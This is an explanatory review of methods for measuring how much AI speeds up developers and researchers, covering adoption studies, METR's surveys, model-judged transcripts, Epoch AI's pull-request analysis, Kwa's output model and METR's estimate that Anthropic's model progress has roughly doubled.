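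A firm may buy AI early because it is growing fast, has unusually good engineers or is about to start a large project. Any of these could raise its output even without AI. If early adopters would have grown by 10% without AI and later adopters by 4%, a difference-in-differences estimate of AI's effect will be 6 percentage points too high.

Chen and Stratton argue that much of the timing of adoption comes from paperwork. Before a firm can use a new tool, it usually has to get legal and security approval and run a small pilot, and the time this takes varies for reasons that may have nothing to do with growth. Their argument is plausible when two firms started the process in the same month, but less convincing when one started two years after the other.

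The usual check is to compare the two groups' trends before either adopted AI. If early adopters were already pulling ahead, the parallel trends assumption is doubtful. But similar past trends don't rule out the possibility that a firm bought AI because it had just won a big contract. Researchers also need to avoid comparing later adopters with early adopters who are still learning, a problem that also arises in stepped-wedge trials. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results from several methods designed to address this problem.

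A better approach is to find something that shifts when firms adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses the dates when firms' contracts with GitHub came up for review. A year after the review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms whose review was still to come. The study is about hiring, but the same dates could be used to study productivity. The result would apply to firms whose decision depended on the review date, which are unlikely to be the keenest users of AI.

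### What this shows about people who refuse trials

METR lost developers because they could decline to take part. The 297 developers in Hua's study didn't have that choice, and all of them had tried Fable 5 within three days of its release, so they probably resemble the developers who turned METR down more than those who joined. They also worked on whatever they liked, which removes the problem of developers withholding tasks from the study.

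People affected by these events lost only one of several models. They still had Opus 4.8 during the Fable 5 suspension and Copilot during Italy's ban, and an outage usually ends within a day. No study here observes heavy users of AI agents working for weeks with no AI at all. These events can therefore show how much people depend on a particular service, but not the total uplift of AI for its heaviest users.

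Staggered adoption comes closer to a comparison with never having had AI, because it can use records from before people had it. A developer who now refuses to work without AI may have done so in 2021, and her employer may still have the data. No volunteer trial can now get that comparison from her. But over several years, other differences between developers can look like uplift. If heavy users would have improved by 5% a year more than other developers even without AI, that would look like an uplift of about 22% after four years. People who still don't use AI are also increasingly unusual, which makes them a worse comparison group.

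*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that natural experiments are more realistic than trials but often lack detailed data on individual tasks. GitHub records when a developer opened a pull request, but not how many hours she spent on it or what she would have attempted without AI. If she never started METR's 20-hour task, it would not appear in the records at all.

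A company could learn more from the next outage by preparing for it. Suppose half of its teams use one AI supplier and half use another. Every Monday, developers list their tasks for the week and forecast the hours, as METR's participants did, and they log their time as they work. When one supplier has an outage, the company compares the change in output between the two halves over the following two weeks, which is long enough to include most of the catching up. It would need to record who switched to the other supplier and repeat the comparison over many outages, because a single one would be too noisy. Nobody would have to agree to work without AI, but the comparison would only measure the effect on output of losing it for a few hours.

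## Estimating uplift without a comparison group

Most heavy users of AI will not join a control group, and outages rarely last long enough to create one. Researchers can still record how long tasks take these people with AI, Y(1), but they have to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without it, Y(0). They can ask the participants, have an AI model estimate it, or work backwards from total output. Uplift, expressed as a speed-up, is Y(0)/Y(1), so an estimate of Y(0) that is twice the true value doubles the estimated uplift. Averaging over many tasks reduces random errors but not a consistent tendency to overestimate.

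### What people believe AI adds

METR's survey of 349 technical workers ran from February to April 2026. Respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. The survey distinguished speed from value. Speed is how much longer someone's tasks would have taken without AI. Value is how much more their work is worth with AI to them, their team or its leaders, whichever tasks they do.

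METR asked participants how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of them, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of last month's value they would have delivered without AI. Across the three questions, the median estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value with AI, compared with 3 times the speed. METR worded the fraction question so that the answer should be roughly one divided by the number of months, but the answers didn't match, which suggests that people don't have a firm idea of how much AI increases the value of their work.

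METR removed only 10 of 359 respondents for inconsistent or impossible answers. But consistent answers are weak evidence of accurate ones, because someone who wrongly believes that AI doubles her output can answer every question consistently. The survey's weakest assumption is that people know how they would have done without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong about that by about 40 percentage points.

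There are signs of the same error here. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have corrected or overcorrected their answers because they knew about the first trial, or they may do different work.

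Nonresponse can also bias a survey. People can answer one without giving up AI, but only about 2% of those METR emailed replied. Staff and their contacts replied far more often. People who use AI more reported larger gains, so if they were also more likely to reply, the medians overstate the gains for technical workers in general.

### The price of a month without AI

METR also tried to find out what people would want in return for losing AI for a month. It reports that the median respondent would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep it. If AI makes a person's work u times as valuable, losing it removes 1 − 1/u of that value. This share is 29% when u is 1.4 and 50% when u is 2, so the median answer fits the bottom of the range from the value questions.

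That agreement may be partly luck. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 guess people's salaries from their employer and location, and some respondents gave amounts larger than their estimated salaries. Employers also collect much of the benefit of AI, so an employee might not pay much for a tool that doubles her output, or she might pay a lot because she hates working without it.

Researchers trying to recruit a control group would probably need to offer more than 29%. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to keep it, and half the respondents named a higher figure. METR suggests giving the question real consequences by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. If researchers randomly chose who lost it among people who had named the same price, the survey would also produce a control group.

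AI companies have relied on smaller surveys of their own staff. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic had used in a risk report and thought it provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers may be less attached to the tools, though they too have to imagine a team without AI.

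### A model as the judge

Amy Deng of METR replaced people's guesses with a model's. She analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven METR technical staff had produced in January 2026. For each person and day, she calculated:

Time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

The estimate of time with AI was the sum of the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if several agents were running. For the time without AI, GPT-4o first summarised the agent's work, keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same successful output by hand. Rejected work and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

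The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5.

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually higher. An error of that size matters little when the estimated speedup is 13x, but an estimated speedup of 1.5x could really be a slowdown. The human estimates were also guesses, and 26 of the 34 came from people judging their own sessions. Nobody redid the work without AI, so the check shows that the judge and the staff roughly agree, but not whether their estimates are accurate.

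The measured time with AI can also be wrong. If someone reads an agent's code for half an hour without typing, most of that half hour goes uncounted and the factor comes out too high. A single short message counts as ten minutes, which can make the factor too low.

### A dashboard nobody would have built by hand

Even a perfect judge would overstate the benefit, because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher works with an agent for four hours. She spends two hours fixing bugs that would have taken her four hours by hand, and two hours building an interactive dashboard that would have taken her 12, which she would have skipped without AI. The transcripts show 16 hours of work done in four, a fourfold speedup.

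She would never have spent 12 hours on a dashboard without AI, so the dashboard must be worth less to her than 12 hours of her usual work. If it is worth six hours of her usual work, she has produced ten hours' worth of work in four hours, and her uplift in value is 2.5x.

The dashboard's value also has a lower bound, if she spends her time sensibly. She could have used those two hours to do another four hours' worth of bug fixes, so she should build the dashboard only if it is worth at least that much. Her uplift in value is then between 2 and 4 times. But if she built it for fun and nobody looks at it, her four hours produced only the four hours' worth of bug fixes, so AI added nothing that day.

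METR's staff did a lot of this kind of task substitution. One of them estimated the times for eight pull requests and said that the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. In an Anthropic survey that Deng cites, staff said the same of 27% of the work they did with Claude.

Transcripts also leave out the rest of the job. If a researcher codes for four hours with a time savings factor of 4 and spends four hours in meetings, her eight hours of work would have taken 20 hours without AI, which is 2.5 times as long. For these reasons, Deng calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on uplift. The bound is soft because AI might help even more with work outside the transcripts, such as writing or analysis in a chat window, though she doubts it did for these seven people.

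She suggests testing the method against a randomised trial. That would be the most useful check, but it needs people willing to do some of the same work without AI.

### Days that contain more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI, a research group, adapted the method to public data on 41 core contributors to the repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, read each merged pull request and estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to write it without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, split the hours evenly over the days on which the contributor had saved changes, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

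| Quarter | Working days analysed | Days with at least 12 hours of unaided work | Days with at least 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day, so Epoch AI doesn't need to know how long the contributors actually worked. If the estimates are right, contributors must have had some help on the days counted in the last column. The share rises steeply whichever quarter you start from, although the first quarter covers only 101 days and its true share could easily have been 1% or 5%.

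The judge is again the weak point. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, so one model could estimate 24 hours for a day's work that another puts at 10. Someone who works on a change for three days but saves it only on the last will also seem to have done all the work on that last day. The upward trend would probably hold if the error in the estimates were constant, but not if it grew. It could grow if AI-written code has become longer for the same function, because the models might give the longer code more credit.

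Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, for the same reason as Deng. It gives no average uplift. On most days the estimated work was no more than a person could do by hand, and calculating uplift for those days would require knowing the hours the contributor actually spent.

### From eight times the code to research output

A company can also measure total output instead of individual tasks. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did before they had capable agents, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In July 2026, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what an eightfold rise would imply for research. He gives the result as his own opinion and notes that some colleagues disagree.

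Kwa starts from the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

Research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and other work includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Suppose AI multiplies the amount of code by M and leaves the amount of other work unchanged. Dividing output after AI by output before it gives the researcher uplift:

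U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83, so AI is as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times as fast at everything. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because extra code is worth less and less without more thinking to go with it.

Kwa set β to 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. The uplift estimate depends heavily on this choice, rising from 1.87 when β is 0.3 to 4.29 when β is 0.7.

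### Why substitutability hardly matters

The Cobb-Douglas function also fixes how well code can substitute for other work, by setting the elasticity of substitution, σ, to 1. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula in which σ can vary. The higher σ is, the more easily code and other work can replace each other. When σ is low, more of either is of little use without more of the other.

| σ | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift U |
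| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time from coding to everything else. To produce eight times the code, they would then need AI to make coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same amount. U is near 2.8 in both cases.

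This stability is partly a coincidence. Near σ = 1, a change in σ shifts the logarithm of U by approximately:

β(1 − β) × [ (ln M)²/2 − ln M ] × (σ − 1)

The square bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M ≈ 7.4. At M = 8, raising σ by one would add only about 0.02 to the logarithm. At M = 20 it would add about 0.37, and U would depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured. Code output at Anthropic has been rising quickly, so the same calculation may be far less reliable a year later.

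### Longer code, less useful code

AI may write more lines to do the same thing. Kwa found that ten developers from METR's first trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If we take 1.83, the middle of that range, as the number of times longer Anthropic's code is than it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4 times and the uplift falls to 2.1.

Kwa replies that most of the rise came late. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times early in 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. AI was already writing most of the code by the time output reached 2.5 times the old level, and he doesn't think newer models are much wordier. This is a fairly good reply, because even if all of the first 2.5-fold rise were padding, the remaining 3.2-fold rise would give an uplift of 1.8.

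Barely useful code is harder to rule out. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws a project's tasks as a diagram and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. The formula already gives less weight to extra code, but it assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and they may instead write code because it has become fun. One commenter on Kwa's post said they could now test more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before.

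Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, thinks the objections together defeat the argument. If code is 1.5 times as long and around half of it has very little value, he puts the real increase at closer to 2.5 times, and the formula then gives an uplift of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of uplift is about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up routine code more than important code.

The calculation also compares Anthropic in 2026 with Anthropic several years earlier. New staff, better internal tools and different projects could all have changed how much code people write, and the estimate of AI uplift would include any such change.

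### How fast the models themselves improve

For forecasters, the pace of AI progress matters more than the amount of code written. METR tried to measure that pace directly in its assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

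METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR fitted one line to the index scores from before October 2025 and another to those from after it, and estimated that the second line was 1.9 times as steep as the first.

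| Analysis | Acceleration |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Estimates under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not uncertainty from other analysis choices, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is assumed to be distributed. METR thought that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

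Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. The unreleased models also made it harder to explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. However, dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a smaller acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier pace, still fits well. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later pace look faster by comparison.

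### The share that METR credits to AI

An acceleration counts as uplift only to the extent that AI caused it, and other factors might have contributed. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had since become the main cause.

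Interviewees gave different explanations. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI. METR reached the 80% by weighing the evidence and making a judgment, which it called substantially uncertain. There is no published calculation that produces the figure.

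Outsiders can't repeat that judgment because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the full version. Anthropic also removed key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where the gaps mattered, and its headline conclusions remained intact.

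Estimating AI's share of the increase is therefore the weakest step for an outside reader, and it is also the step that turns a measurement of progress into an estimate of uplift. If the overall pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would raise the pace to 1.8 times its original level, or 1.74 times (2^0.8) if the increase is split on a logarithmic scale. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7. If AI accounted for only 40%, the two methods would give 1.4 and 1.3.

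These differences matter because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI automating research. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Because the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can say with much confidence whether the speedup is above or below two.

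### Why the answers should differ

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four on everything else. AI lets her write eight times as much code per hour and doesn't help with her other work. Different methods could each give a different estimate of uplift in her laboratory, even if they all measured it perfectly.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much faster does she code? | 8 | 8 times |
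| How much longer would today's work take by hand? | (4 × 8 + 4) / 8 | 4.5 times |
| How much more is her work worth? | 8^0.5 | 2.8 times |
| How much faster does research advance? | 2.83^0.55 | 1.8 times |
| How much faster do the models improve? | 0.5 × 1.77 + 0.5 | 1.4 times |

Transcripts measure the change in her coding speed, since they cover only work done with AI. A survey question about speed measures the 4.5 figure, because it also covers the half of her day that AI didn't affect. Her work is worth only 2.8 times as much, since she writes a lot of extra code that is less useful than her first few hundred lines. Kwa's model and METR's value questions are both meant to estimate this last figure.

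Research advances more slowly than that because it also needs computing power for experiments, and faster researchers don't have more of it. The exponent of 0.55, which Kwa cites, is Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of how much researchers' work matters relative to computing power. Finally, models improve through better methods and more training compute. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and AI speeds up only the improvement in methods, the overall pace rises to 1.4 times its earlier rate.

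The published estimates also cover different people at different times. Deng studied seven METR employees in January, METR surveyed workers at many organisations in the spring, and Kwa used Anthropic's code from the second quarter. METR's assessment describes Anthropic in October, after the company had built stronger models.

### Do the estimates agree?

As a check, Cotra runs the same steps backwards, starting from METR's doubling of overall progress. If methods and training compute contributed equally before, methods would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty in the speed-up and in AI's share of it. She then assumes that researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, so she squares the range and finds that AI would have to speed up researchers by about four to nine times. She raises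 this to perhaps ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

That is well above Kwa's 2.5. Researcher uplift may have grown a lot between the spring and October, or one of the estimates may be wrong. But the low end of METR's range fits Kwa's figure quite well. If overall progress is 1.3 times as fast entirely because of AI, methods must improve 1.6 times as fast and researchers must be about 2.6 times as productive. METR's assessment and Kwa's model are therefore compatible, but only because both are so uncertain.

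Cotra also points out that her tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls in October, when they put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times. This is weaker support than it looks, because people asked how much faster they work tend to think of the tasks they now do, including dashboards they would never have built by hand. In the invented laboratory, a researcher who answered accurately would say 4.5, although AI had made her only 2.8 times as productive.
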